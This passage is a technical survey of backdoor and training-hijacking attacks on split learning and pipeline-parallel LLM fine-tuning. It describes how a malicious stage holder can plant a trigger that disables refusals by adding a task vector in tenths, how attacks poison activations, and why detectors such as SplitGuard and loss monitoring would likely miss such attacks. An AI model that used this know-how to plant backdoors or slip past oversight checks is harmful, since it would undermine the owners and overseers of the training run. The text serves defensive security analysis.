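It is also unclear how much of the backdoor, if any, is in the client's layers. The server trains its own layers on triggered images in SFI's finetune step, and on poisoned activations with the target label in IBAS. If the client's layers pass on only some trace of the white square, the server's layers could supply the rest of the backdoor. A simple test would be to attach the attacked client's layers to clean later layers and check whether the trigger still has any effect, but neither *Chronic Poisoning* nor *IBAS* reports this test. Their success rates therefore measure the combined effect of the malicious server's own layers and its gradients, and gradients alone may achieve much less. *Dullahan* (2024) relies entirely on the server's own layers, so it belongs with the attacks in the next section.

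### Poisoned activations

Most backdoors that work through activations come from vertical split learning, with the server holding the labels. Vertical federated learning is a broader name for the same arrangement. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that combines its own records with data from a health centre and a maker of wearable devices. A dishonest device maker could try to make the model approve an application it would otherwise reject. It can't change the insurer's layers directly, so it has to teach them a trigger through the activations it sends.

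The attacker also can't change the labels, so it has to find examples that already have the label it wants and attach its trigger to those. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem for an attacker that knows one example of the target class. The attacker sends its honest activations for a record whose label it doesn't know and notes the size of the gradient that comes back. The next time that record comes up, it sends the activations of its known example instead. If the record belongs to another class, the substitution makes the server's prediction worse and the gradient gets much larger. If the gradient stays small, the record probably belongs to the target class.

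The attacker then adds a pattern to the activations of the records it selected. It picks the positions in the activation vector that vary most, then adds a fixed amount to the first two, subtracts it from the next two, and so on. By default, this amount is 0.4 times the typical spread of those positions, so the result does not look far out of range. During training, the attacker randomly drops parts of the pattern and varies its strength so that the server's layers do not learn one exact version. It poisons only 1% of the examples.

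With two participants, each holding half of every record, the VILLAIN attack succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts across six data sets, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 98.7%. The success rate falls as the attacker's share of the input shrinks, and with 16 participants it was 23.6%.

The "trigger vector" attack mentioned earlier, from *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024), replaces the activations instead of adding to them. The attacker needs a small set of examples from the target class. It uses the mean-shift algorithm to find the point where those examples' activations are most densely packed, and sends that point repeatedly during training. The server's layers learn to associate this point strongly with the target class.

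A single published success rate is weak evidence of how well an attack of this type works. Zhao and colleagues reran nine such attacks under one set of conditions and got quite different results from the published ones. VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.99%, which is chance. The attack by He and colleagues reached 88% on CIFAR-10 and between 72% and 100% on five more realistic data sets. When it targeted every class at once on a set of satellite images, it succeeded completely for the most common class and failed for all the others. The rerun used a different optimiser and client network from the original VILLAIN experiments, and Zhao and colleagues say that even small changes of this kind can decide whether an attack works. Another attack dropped from 100% to 0% within two passes over the data and was back at 100% two passes later.

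They also argue that no existing attack is practical, because the attacker needs to know things that a real participant would not, such as what the classes mean or which records belong to the target class. That objection is weaker in post-training, where an outside stage holder will often know roughly what the fine-tuning is for.

Two other attacks in this direction aim to wreck the model, not to implant a hidden behaviour. In *MISA*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023) studied split federated learning, in which many clients train copies of the early layers and a server averages them. The malicious clients, 20 out of 100, send false activations to the server that runs the later layers and also submit bad weights for averaging. Each false activation is 5% the real one and 95% the average for its class, shifted down by one and a half standard deviations. With a standard defence in place, the full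 attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38 points. The false activations alone reduced it by less than 6. Liu and colleagues' Smash Poisoning instead uses past gradients to work out which change to the activations would increase the loss.

### Who supplies the trigger when the model is in use

In VILLAIN's main version and in He and colleagues' attack, the trigger exists only as activations that the attacker sends. Zhao and colleagues explain that every party in vertical split learning has to take part in each prediction, so the attacker is always there to send the trigger.

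The attack stops working once the owner runs the model alone. The later layers have still learned to respond to the pattern, but the earlier layers are unlikely to produce the pattern by accident.

The attack can survive the handover if the trigger is in the input. Bai and colleagues also tested this version, in which the attacker puts the pattern in its part of the raw data and the attacker's layers turn the pattern into unusual activations. Since those layers are part of the finished model, anyone who can supply the input can set off the backdoor. With a trigger covering three pixels or data fields, success was above 98% on five of the six data sets. ImageNette, which has larger pictures, needed a bigger trigger. Success there was 42% at size 14 and 99% at size 42. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), by Xuan, Chen and colleagues, also puts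 the trigger in the attacker's input features. The attacker otherwise follows the protocol, sending activations and updating its layers as agreed.

However, input triggers seem to be weaker. In tests on the satellite images, Zhao and colleagues found that putting the trigger straight into the activations consistently worked better, whether there were two parties or sixteen. They suggest that the input trigger's signal fades as it passes through the attacker's layers.

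The server-side attacks do not have this problem. Their trigger is a patch or pattern in the image, and the backdoor is somewhere in the two halves of the network, both of which the owner needs. SFI and IBAS should therefore work just as well after a handover, as long as nobody retrains or replaces the server's half.

### What an intermediate stage could do with these attacks

The experiments above used images, tables of records or sensor readings, so we can only infer how well each attack would work for the untrusted second holder in the four-stage finance run.

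Basic hijacking should carry over, because the first holder cannot tell what task a gradient belongs to. The attacker might not need a discriminator. It can run text through the public version of the first stage, and Dai and colleagues' results suggest that it could recover much of the training text. It could then choose a separate false target for each activation, as in the toy pipeline.

Planting a text trigger in the first stage this way looks much harder. The first holder computes its weight gradients on the owner's text, which may never contain the trigger. Suppose that in the toy pipeline the first holder, rather than the middle one, has the extra weight d for the rare word. The gradient for d is the incoming gradient multiplied by t, and t is always 0 if the word never appears, so a false gradient can't change d. The attacker can change only the weights that ordinary text uses. In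 a language model, that excludes the first-layer embedding of any word missing from the data. Most other weights are shared between words, so the attacker could still change how the model processes the trigger, but only by also changing how the model processes everything else. A trigger made of common words in an unusual order would be easier to plant.

This kind of attack is easier with images. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, and filters trained on ordinary photographs will also respond to a white square. This may be partly why SFI works even though its clients never see a triggered image.

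The attacker also has little time. SFI's clients trained for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, 50 of them during the implant step, whereas Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for only five. The attacker could send larger gradients to speed up the implant, but most language model training uses some version of the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels out their scale. A hidden text trigger planted through gradients alone is therefore an unlikely threat in a short fine-tuning run. A general change, such as weaker refusals on all prompts, is more plausible because ordinary text is enough to train it. It would also be easier to find, since a tester would not need to know a trigger.

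IBAS fits the last stage better because it depends on changing labels, which the last holder has. That holder could probably also use the public base model in place of the parrot. An intermediate holder could swap in activations for a triggered prompt, but the last stage would still train towards the original response, so the two holders would have to collude to complete the attack.

In a VILLAIN-style attack, an intermediate holder has a clear advantage over a vertical client because it controls everything the later layers receive, while the client controls only a share, such as a half or a sixteenth. But it has the same trouble with labels, because it needs training examples whose responses already show the behaviour it wants, so that it can attach its pattern to them. A finance data set may well contain some favourable advice about a particular investment, but it probably contains no helpful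 answers to requests for malware. The attacker could attach the pattern to helpful answers in general and hope the later layers learn to comply whenever it appears, but that is a guess about how they would generalise.

Even if the later layers learned the pattern, the attack would stop working once the model was handed over, because the attacker could no longer add the pattern to requests. If the same holders also served the model, the attacker could add it to any request, so an owner who plans to host the model that way should treat this as a real threat. False activations meant only to do damage, as in MISA, matter less here because they would probably show up in the loss.

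After a handover, the attacker could still use a pattern it had taught to the later layers if it changed its own weights so that its stage produced the pattern whenever someone typed a certain word. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker changed its own weights and needed no help from the other stages, but teaching the later layers first might make the backdoor harder to find. If those layers already respond strongly to a faint pattern, a smaller change to the attacker's weights could be enough to set off the backdoor, and an inspector would have more trouble finding a smaller change. This is speculation, but it is a reason to watch the messages even when changing the weights looks like the easier attack.

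## Backdoors planted in the attacker's own layers

A stage holder can plant a backdoor in the finished model by changing only its own weights, without teaching the backdoor to the other stages. It can still do the agreed training and compute every message correctly from the weights it has, and the owner will later collect those weights as part of the model. In split learning, *Dullahan* showed that a server could plant a backdoor this way. In April 2026, Ersoy and colleagues did it from an intermediate stage of a language model pipeline.

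### Dullahan: an edit after training

Dullahan attacks U-shaped split learning, where the server sees neither the images nor the labels. The server follows the training protocol to the end, saves the activations it received during the last pass over the data, and then edits its own layers. It never sends false gradients, which Yu and colleagues' SFI depends on.

The server's main problem is that it doesn't know what a triggered image looks like after passing through the client's first layers. It solves this in four steps.

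1. It trains a private copy of the client's first layers, using public images of the same kind as the client's and about a ninth as many. Like feature-space hijacking, this relies on a discriminator, but the pull goes the other way. The server's copy moves towards the client's activations, and the client's layers are left alone.
2. It runs the public images through the copy with and without the trigger, a small white square. It picks out the positions in the activations that change most and records their average values when the square is present.
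3. It sorts its own outputs into clusters, one per class, and finds the cluster closest to its outputs for public images of the target class. The centre of that cluster stands in for the label it cannot see.
4. It trains its own layers to send activations with the trigger's values to that centre, and to keep giving the old outputs for the activations it recorded.

The table gives the attack success rate for each network and data set, with the change in accuracy on clean images in brackets.

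| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2% (+0.06 points) | 90.4% (+0.02) | 75.4% (−1.12) |
| ResNext50 | 76.0% (0.00) | 81.3% (−0.02) | 79.4% (−1.05) |
| VGG16 | 100.0% (−0.08) | 98.3% (−0.43) | 81.4% (−1.18) |

The private copy was rough. With it in front of the real later layers, the model classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 81% with the client's own layers. The attack worked anyway, and on CIFAR-10 it succeeded about 70% of the time or more even when the server did not know the design of the client's layers. The individual figures are not very stable, though. For ResNext50 on MNIST, the success rate ranged from about 60% to almost 100%, depending on how many positions the server used for the trigger.

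*Dullahan* describes its attack as stealthy but tests no detector against it. The paper argues that a client who inspects the gradients will find nothing, which is true because the gradients are genuine. The only defence it tests is adding random noise to the client's training images, which isn't meant to detect anything. In six tests on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell in three, rose in two and stayed the same in one. The heavier noise also reduced the clean models' accuracy by between six and seven points.

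An intermediate stage holder could do something similar between the last training step and the handover. To catch this, the owner would have to check that the weights it received were the ones the holder had been training with.

If the base model is public, the attacker could also skip most of Dullahan's steps and train its stage on its own machines, inside the real model instead of an imitation.

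### A task vector, added in tenths

Ersoy and colleagues' attack begins with training on the attacker's own machines. The attacker downloads the public Llama model and freezes every layer except the four in its own stage, which is the second of four stages. It then trains those layers so that the model gives harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe ones when it is absent. Subtracting the public weights from the trained ones gives a task vector, which lists how much each weight in the stage changed and in which direction.

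Researchers had already found that adding a task vector to a model's weights often gives the model the behaviour the vector came from, and that scaling the vector down gives a weaker version. This is called task arithmetic. In the toy pipeline, the middle holder's weights start at b = 3 and d = 0, and its private training might end at b = 3 and d = 100, so the task vector is 0 for b and 100 for d. If the holder adds a tenth of it, d becomes 10 and the output on an input with the rare word rises from 6 to 16. After ten such additions, d is 100 and the output is 106. Ordinary training still adjusts b along the way, but it never changes d.

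Backdoors had already spread by this kind of arithmetic in model merging, where people combine fine-tuned models by adding or averaging their weights. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), the attacker trains one clean and one poisoned model on similar data, and the difference between their weights is the backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues subtract the base model instead, so their vector also contains whatever the attacker's stage learned from the safe answers. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) traces the threat in merging to the attacker's access to the base model's weights. Ersoy and colleagues' attack depends on the same access, because their vector fits the real run as a result of both starting from the same public weights.

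During the finance run, the attacker trains its stage as agreed and also follows a simple rule. At every 25th step, it adds one tenth of the task vector to its weights, until it has added the whole vector:

new weights = current weights + 0.1 × task vector

Each addition is a tenth of the whole, so there are ten, at steps 25, 50, 75 and so on up to step 250. For the last 500 of the run's 750 steps, the attacker does exactly what an honest holder would do, but its weights already contain the backdoor.

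The only false thing about the attacker's behaviour is that, on ten occasions, its weights change by more than training accounts for.

### What happened to the model

After the run, the model gave unsafe replies to 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model cleanly fine-tuned on the same finance data. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by the researchers, reports that the attacked model behaved much like the clean one when the trigger was absent. The trigger therefore accounts for roughly 74 percentage points, and an owner who tested the model without it would see about as many unsafe replies as finance training normally causes.

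The validation loss, measured on examples held back from training, hardly changed. The model learned its finance task about as well as it would have without the attack.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model safety training, using harmful requests paired with good answers. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests, so an owner can't assume that a routine round of safety training will remove a backdoor planted by a malicious holder. The safety training was fairly gentle, with 500 steps at a tenth of the learning rate used for the finance task, so this result doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive longer or stronger training.

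Ersoy and colleagues also tried adding the whole task vector at once at the start of the run. That caused a huge spike in the validation loss, which anyone watching would have noticed, and the later safety training erased the backdoor. They conclude that the gradual method is stealthier and more robust.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less clear because the two runs differ in more than the size of the additions. The early backdoor went through all 750 steps of finance training before the safety training began, while the gradual one was complete only at step 250 and went through the remaining 500. The spike may also have produced large corrections in all four stages that partly undid the backdoor. The paper doesn't say which of these mattered.

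"Erased" may also be too strong a word, since we know only that the trigger stopped working in the test. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that later alignment training deactivates backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data without eliminating them. If the same applies to backdoors planted directly in the weights, further training might bring one back, though nobody has checked this for the pipeline attack.

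Other work also suggests that backdoors written directly into weights can last. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadEdit, an attack that rewrites the parameters of specific layers in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor remained after later fine-tuning. The BadEdit attacker has the whole model and edits it before release, which is much easier than attacking as the holder of one stage during someone else's training run.

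The 94% is hard to generalise from this experiment. A second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the replies were safe. The attacker trained on different examples from the same collection as the test requests, so the figure may be lower for other kinds of harmful request. The experiment also used only one fine-tuning data set, which is not enough to establish the abstract's claim that the attack works "independent of the learned domain or dataset". The claim may well be true, since the attacker prepares its vector without the finance data.

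### Why one stage can be enough

A quarter of the layers can take over the behaviour of the whole model, partly because of how language models pass information from layer to layer. Each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and the next layer works from the updated list. By the second stage, that list can already carry information about the request and the trigger word. Whatever the second stage adds is available to all later layers.

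The attacker's stage only has to detect the trigger and then stop the model from refusing, because the rest of the model can write the harmful answer. There is a good deal of research on how much of a model each of these two tasks requires.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers. When the researchers removed this direction, chat models stopped refusing most harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that they had distinct directions, although steering along them had much the same effect. In either case, a stage that can shift a few directions in its output has a good chance of affecting refusals. But the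 2024 experiment removed the direction at every layer, whereas a stage holder can change only its own layers, so later layers could in principle restore refusal.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, give the best evidence that this often doesn't happen. They fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples, allowing only four layers to change. When these were the first four layers, refusals fell from over 90% to between 0% and 32% in all six models. Two of the models have 48 layers, so the attacker controlled a twelfth of the layers in those models.

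Attacking from the last four layers was less effective than attacking from the first four. Refusals collapsed in five of the models, but OLMo-2-13B kept refusing more than half the time. Qwen2.5-14B refused at most 3% of requests after this attack, yet Llama Guard rated no more than 2% of its answers unsafe. Attacking from the first four layers made at least half the answers unsafe in every model.

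These experiments show that a small block of layers can switch off refusal, but they did not test four layers in the middle of the model. They also removed refusals for everyone, whereas the attacker in the pipeline needs to remove them only when a trigger is present.

An owner might hope to protect the model by keeping the layers that matter most for refusal and giving outsiders the rest. Some evidence suggests such layers exist. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identified a small group of adjacent middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that strengthening or weakening the 13th layer of Llama 3 greatly changed how often the model refused.

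However, Lee and colleagues found that an attacker can work around such layers. They first located the depth at which replacing a damaged model's activations with clean ones restored refusals, which was around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then froze the first 18 of the 32 layers and repeated the attack on the rest. Refusals still fell to 1% or less, and the depth at which clean activations restored them moved to layer 27 or 28. Freezing did protect this model when the attack used only five or ten harmful examples, but an attacker who trains its stage on its own machines can use as many as it likes.

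Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (*Localizing Safety Alignment*, 2026) ran the experiment in the other direction and got what looks like the opposite result. They copied weights from a model trained to refuse into a matching model without that training. They mainly copied the weights of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Copying the most useful block of four layers restored only 13 of 100 refusals, and copying the MLP weights of all 28 layers restored 61.

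I think the two results are consistent. The layers run one after another, so producing a refusal may require many of them, while changing a few can be enough to prevent one. That would make refusal easier for an attacker to break than for an engineer to build. If that is right, Ersoy and colleagues' attack succeeded because changing a few layers was enough, not because refusal is stored in the second stage.

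The stage also has to recognise the trigger. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose makers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models had recognised the phrase by a point between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. The parts that responded to it overlapped with the parts that normally set the output language, so the backdoor mostly reused existing parts of the model.

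Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Layers 3 to 7 combined the pieces of the phrase into one signal at its last token. The middle layers carried the signal along without adding much, and the last layer did most of the conversion into French words. This backdoor spans the model's whole depth, as one would expect when every layer took part in learning it. A stage holder, by contrast, has to fit both recognising the trigger and steering the model into its own layers, and rely on the later layers to respond as they normally would.

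Changing the activations at a single layer can be enough to produce that response. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Adding one feature at layer 15 of the same model made it continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French, without any trigger. The method worked poorly for German, which the model had seen much less of in training. Many other features reliably detected the trigger, but switching them on or off had little effect on the output. Recognising the trigger and controlling the behaviour are therefore separate tasks, and the attacker's stage has to do both.

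The second of four stages covers the model from 25% to 50% of its depth. If other models resemble Gaperon, that is a convenient position for an attacker, because the earlier layers have already processed the trigger word and half the layers remain. Ersoy and colleagues say they chose the second stage only as an example of an intermediate one. They did not look inside the attacked model to see how the backdoor works, and a harmful backdoor may not behave like a language switch.

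### What nobody has tried

The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model, well below the size at which anyone would need a pipeline, and the attacker held a quarter of its layers. Orion-100B had 16 stages, so a participant holding one stage would have a much smaller share. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a twelfth of the layers can be enough to remove refusals from a 14-billion-parameter model. Nobody has shown that the same is true of a triggered backdoor, or of any model near 100 billion parameters.

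Ersoy and colleagues updated all the weights and left adapters to future work. Many people fine-tune with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. If the owner keeps its own copy of the frozen weights and collects only the adapters, the attacker has to fit its backdoor into far fewer weights. This may not be much of an obstacle, because Lee and colleagues used adapters in most of their attacks, including ones that removed refusals almost completely, though again without a trigger.

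They also write that the attack would apply to reinforcement learning, but they did not test it. The claim is plausible, because a holder can add a task vector to its weights whatever the loss is. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen attacked decentralised reinforcement learning in *Hail to the Thief*, with success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 rounds. But their attackers shared poisoned answers for other participants to learn from, so the results are weak evidence about what a malicious stage could do.

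Replicas would probably make the attack harder, though this reasoning is untested. If they average their weights, the averaging dilutes the attacker's addition, as it did in the earlier example with three copies of b. The attacker could make up for this with a larger addition, but its copy would then stand out more from the others. If the replicas average their weight gradients instead, a secret change to one copy does not reach the others, and the owner may collect a clean copy at the end. To spread the backdoor, the attacker would have to submit a false gradient. In both cases the attacker has to share weights or a gradient that don't match its data, so it loses the main advantage of this attack.

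Finally, the experiment included no defence apart from the safety training. Nobody ran a detector on the traffic or the weights, or recomputed the attacker's steps. The attack went undetected, but the loss curve was the only check, so we don't know whether better checks would detect it.

### Whether watching the model learn gives any security

One lesson Gensyn draws is that "learning based verification systems may not provide any security". The post does not define the term, but it seems to mean checks that accept a participant's work as long as the model keeps improving, because the explanation that follows is about training metrics and task performance.

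The claim holds for this attack. A verifier that watched only the validation loss would have approved the run, and better measurements of the finance task would not have helped, because the backdoor does nothing until someone types the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes the same point about a small model that answers factual questions. When the trigger phrase is present, the model agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests. Its accuracy on ordinary questions does not change, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find it.

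Watching the loss does provide some security, contrary to the general claim that it provides none, but nowhere near enough to call a model safe. It would have caught the version of this attack that added everything at once, and it also catches attackers who only want to wreck the run. A careful attacker therefore has to work gradually, which takes time and gives others more chances to notice the changes.

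The claim also doesn't cover checks that look at something other than learning. The paper on trigger phrases reports that the trigger can be read from the fine-tuned weights, even though the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal it. A verifier that repeated the attacker's computation would find a mismatch at any of the ten steps with an addition, so its chances of detecting the attack depend on how many steps it can repeat.

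The additions may even be large enough to notice without repeating anything. The attacker trained privately for 500 steps at the same learning rate as the finance run, and each addition applies a tenth of the resulting weight change in a single step. That would equal 50 ordinary steps of movement if all 500 had pointed the same way, but only about two if their directions had been random, because random steps mostly cancel out. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Ersoy and colleagues did not report it, but anyone who reran their experiment could measure it by saving the weights before and after step 25.

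## Monitoring the traffic between stages

The owner of a pipeline run usually cannot see inside an outside holder's machine, but can read what the machine sends. Either party to a connection, or a trusted machine between them, can copy and check the activations and activation gradients that cross it. Split learning researchers built the first detectors of this kind to catch training hijacking, in which a server sends gradients for a task of its own. SENTINEL, a detector for language model pipelines, is designed to detect sabotage. A holder that edits its own weights is committing neither hijacking nor sabotage, though these detectors might still flag it.

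### Checking gradients against the agreed task

A client that suspects hijacking cannot rely on the server's figures for the model's accuracy, because a dishonest server can train a legitimate model on the side and report that model's results. Nor can the client detect hijacking by testing its own activations. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) trained clients with an honest server and with one that used random labels, then fitted a simple classifier to each client's activations. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier was 81.5% accurate after honest training and 83.2% accurate after training on random labels. The activations evidently keep enough information about the images to classify them, whatever the server is doing.

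SplitGuard, a detector for hijacking servers, tests the gradients that the server sends back to the client. In about one batch in ten, the client replaces the true labels with random ones. An honest server will then send gradients that push towards wrong answers, and these should differ from the usual ones in direction and size. A hijacking server trains towards a target that doesn't depend on the labels, so its gradients shouldn't change. The client discards the gradients from false batches after examining them. The server's layers still train on the false labels, but this made no consistent difference to the model's accuracy.

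To compute a score, the client measures the angle θ₁ between the false-label gradients and the ordinary ones, and the difference d₁ between their average sizes. It then splits the ordinary gradients into two random halves and takes the same measurements, θ₂ and d₂, to see how much they vary anyway. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the comparison is:

S = (θ₁d₁ − θ₂d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

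The function 1/(1 + e^(−7S)) converts S into a score between 0 and 1. If the false-label gradients are at an angle of 1.5 radians (86 degrees) to the ordinary ones and differ in size by 0.4, while the two halves of the ordinary gradients differ by 0.5 radians in angle and 0.1 in size, then S is (0.6 − 0.05)/0.5 = 1.1 and the score is above 0.999. If false labels make no difference, both comparisons give 0.5 radians and 0.1, so S is 0 and the score is 0.5. Erdoğan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9.

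Fu, Ma and colleagues later showed in *Focusing on Pinocchio’s Nose* that a malicious server can evade SplitGuard. Their detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, checks for a pattern that honest training produces without any change to the labels. Two pictures of cats tend to have more similar gradients than a cat and a lorry. At every step, the client computes the cosine similarity of each pair of gradients in the batch, then averages the same-label pairs and the different-label pairs separately. In a batch of two cats and two lorries, if the two same-label pairs average 0.75 and the four different-label pairs average 0.2, the gap is 0.55. Under hijacking, the two averages should be close together.

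Gradients Scrutinizer combines this gap with two other measurements. One is how badly a smooth curve fits the averages over time, since training against a discriminator tends to be unstable. The other is how much the two groups' ranges overlap once the client has removed the extremes. The formula is:

score = σ(6 × (G × E × V − 0.8))

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). G is the gap raised to the power 0.8, and E and V are logarithmic terms that grow as the fitting error and the overlap shrink. The score is about 0.59 for a gap of 0.55, a fitting error of 0.02 and an overlap of 0.2, and about 0.01 for a gap of 0.02, an error of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.9. A score below 0.49 counts as hijacking. Fu and colleagues chose this threshold and the formula's seven settings using Fashion-MNIST. The client starts checking at the 50th step and bases each decision on a window of ten steps.

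Fu and colleagues also give a proof that the expected gap is zero under hijacking, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The proof relies on the hijacker's gradient formula containing no labels. The formula does contain the activations, and cats and lorries produce different activations, so the average gradient can differ between classes even without labels. The gap should still be smaller than in honest training, but how much smaller has to be measured, and a threshold that suits one data set may not suit another.

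*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) says that both earlier detectors can be almost perfectly accurate with the right settings, but that they are fragile because they have so many. SplitOut's own detector needs fewer settings. Before the real run, the client trains the whole network by itself for one pass over about 1% of its data and saves the gradients that reach its own layers as examples of honest gradients. During the real run, it compares each new gradient with the saved ones using the local outlier factor, a standard method.

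The local outlier factor measures how much sparser a point's surroundings are than its neighbours' surroundings. If the saved gradients are typically one unit from their neighbours, and a new gradient is four units from the nearest saved ones, its factor is about four. An ordinary gradient has a factor of about one. The client raises the alarm when most of the last ten gradients are outliers. This simple method worked in the experiments because honest gradients formed a tight cluster and hijacking gradients were scattered widely around it.

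SplitGuard and SplitOut each caught every instance of feature-space hijacking in 100 runs per data set. Their false alarm rates were very different:

| Detector and rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Share of first pass before detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, one low score | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 12% |
| SplitGuard, majority vote over groups of scores | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 65% |
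| SplitOut, 1% of the data | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 1.3% |

SplitGuard's false alarms occur mainly when the model has not learned much yet. False labels increased the angle between gradients by about 60 degrees on MNIST but only about 10 on the CIFAR data sets, where the model was much less accurate. SplitOut's false alarms fell to zero when the client used more of its data for the reference set.

SplitOut also detected the discriminator-based backdoor attack from *How to backdoor split learning* in every run, and it caught between 98% and 100% of attackers who mixed hijacking gradients with honest ones. But all the attacks tested pulled the client's layers towards the attacker's own model and began at the first step. As Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge, an attack that starts after some honest training might give different results, and honest gradients from late in a run might look like outliers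 compared with a reference set from the beginning. The later server-side backdoors, SFI and IBAS, both start with honest training, and IBAS would probably be harder to catch because it keeps the ordinary task loss.

### An attacker that does the agreed task

All three detectors test whether the incoming gradients belong to the agreed task. In the toy pipeline, suppose the middle holder has secretly set d, its weight for the rare word, to 10. On ordinary text, it sends the same numbers as an honest holder. If the first holder ran SplitGuard, false labels would change the gradients as expected, and the test would show nothing wrong.

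In a real model, the edited weights probably affect ordinary text somewhat, so the match would not be exact. But the attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline backdoor still computes real gradients of the finance loss from its current weights. Those gradients depend on the labels, so SplitGuard should pass them. Examples that need similar corrections should still get similar gradients, so Gradients Scrutinizer should pass them too.

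SplitOut has a slightly better chance because it flags any departure from honest gradients. The additions to the weights are permanent, so if they shifted the gradients noticeably, the shift would last long enough for the majority vote to detect it. But the validation loss hardly moved in that attack, and ordinary training also shifts the gradients, so SplitOut would probably miss it too. Nobody has run any of the three detectors against the pipeline backdoor.

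Two of the detectors also need labels, and it is unclear what "same label" should mean for text. Each position's label is the next token, so a typical batch would have many pairs that share a comma or the word "the", and few that share anything informative. The model also uses earlier tokens to process later ones, so the activation gradient at one position combines the effect of its own label with contributions from the loss at every later position.

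Labelling whole examples looks more promising. In the finance run, the owner could compare conversations about tax with conversations about shares. In safety training, it could compare requests the model should refuse with requests it should answer. This would work only if examples in the same category need similar corrections, which nobody has checked.

SplitGuard is easier to adapt. Erdoğan and colleagues argue that it should work on any type of data, though they tested it only on images. For text, the owner could leave the input unchanged and give the last holder random tokens as labels. A pretrained model assigns random tokens a much lower probability than real text, so the gradients should react strongly from the first step, and false alarms caused by an untrained model should be rarer. The test depends on the last holder using the labels it receives.

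SplitOut needs the fewest changes because it never compares labels. The owner would run a small sample of the finance data through the whole public model and record the gradients at each boundary. This is easy with a model of 1 billion parameters. If the model is too large for one machine, the owner could load the layers from disk in turn, which would be slow but might be bearable for a few batches.

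These checks are still worth running against hijacking itself. An intermediate holder could use false gradients to weaken refusals in the stages before it, and these gradients might well stand out from finance gradients. However, the detectors check only the gradients sent to earlier stages, not the activations the attacker sends to later ones.

### Trusted machines between the stages

SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, monitors traffic in both directions by routing every message between two stages through a trusted verifier. The verifier doesn't need a graphics card, because it only compares lists of numbers. They estimate that it costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains a stage. Repeating all the work on duplicate machines would catch every attack in their comparison, but would halve the speed of training.

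For each stage, the verifier keeps a moving average of the activations and another of the activation gradients. At every step, it updates the activation average to 90% of the old average plus 10% of the mean of the new messages. If the stored value at one position is 2 and the new values there average 3, the stored value becomes 2.1. For gradients, the proportions are 80% and 20%.

The verifier then measures how far each replica's message is from the average in four ways.

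- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding numbers.
- The normalised Euclidean distance rescales both lists to the same mean and spread before averaging the squared gaps, so it responds to the pattern more than the size.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of positions where one number is positive and the other negative.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both lists onto random directions and compares how the results are distributed.

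The verifiers flag a message if it fails any one of the four tests, because different attacks show up in different measurements. On C4, a large collection of web text, the best single distance gave an F1 score of 79.0 against a mixture of attacks, and all four together gave 87.8. The F1 score combines precision (the share of accused workers that were malicious) with recall (the share of malicious workers that the verifiers caught), and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

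The thresholds for each distance come from its recent history. The verifier sorts the deviations from the past 100 steps and finds the quartiles, the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the list. It flags a new deviation that differs from the middle quartile by at least k times the gap between the outer two. With quartiles of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and k = 1.5, the limit is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the verifier flags any deviation that is at least 1.6 or at most 0.4. The lower threshold helps catch a lazy holder that sends back the average, because its deviation would be suspiciously small.

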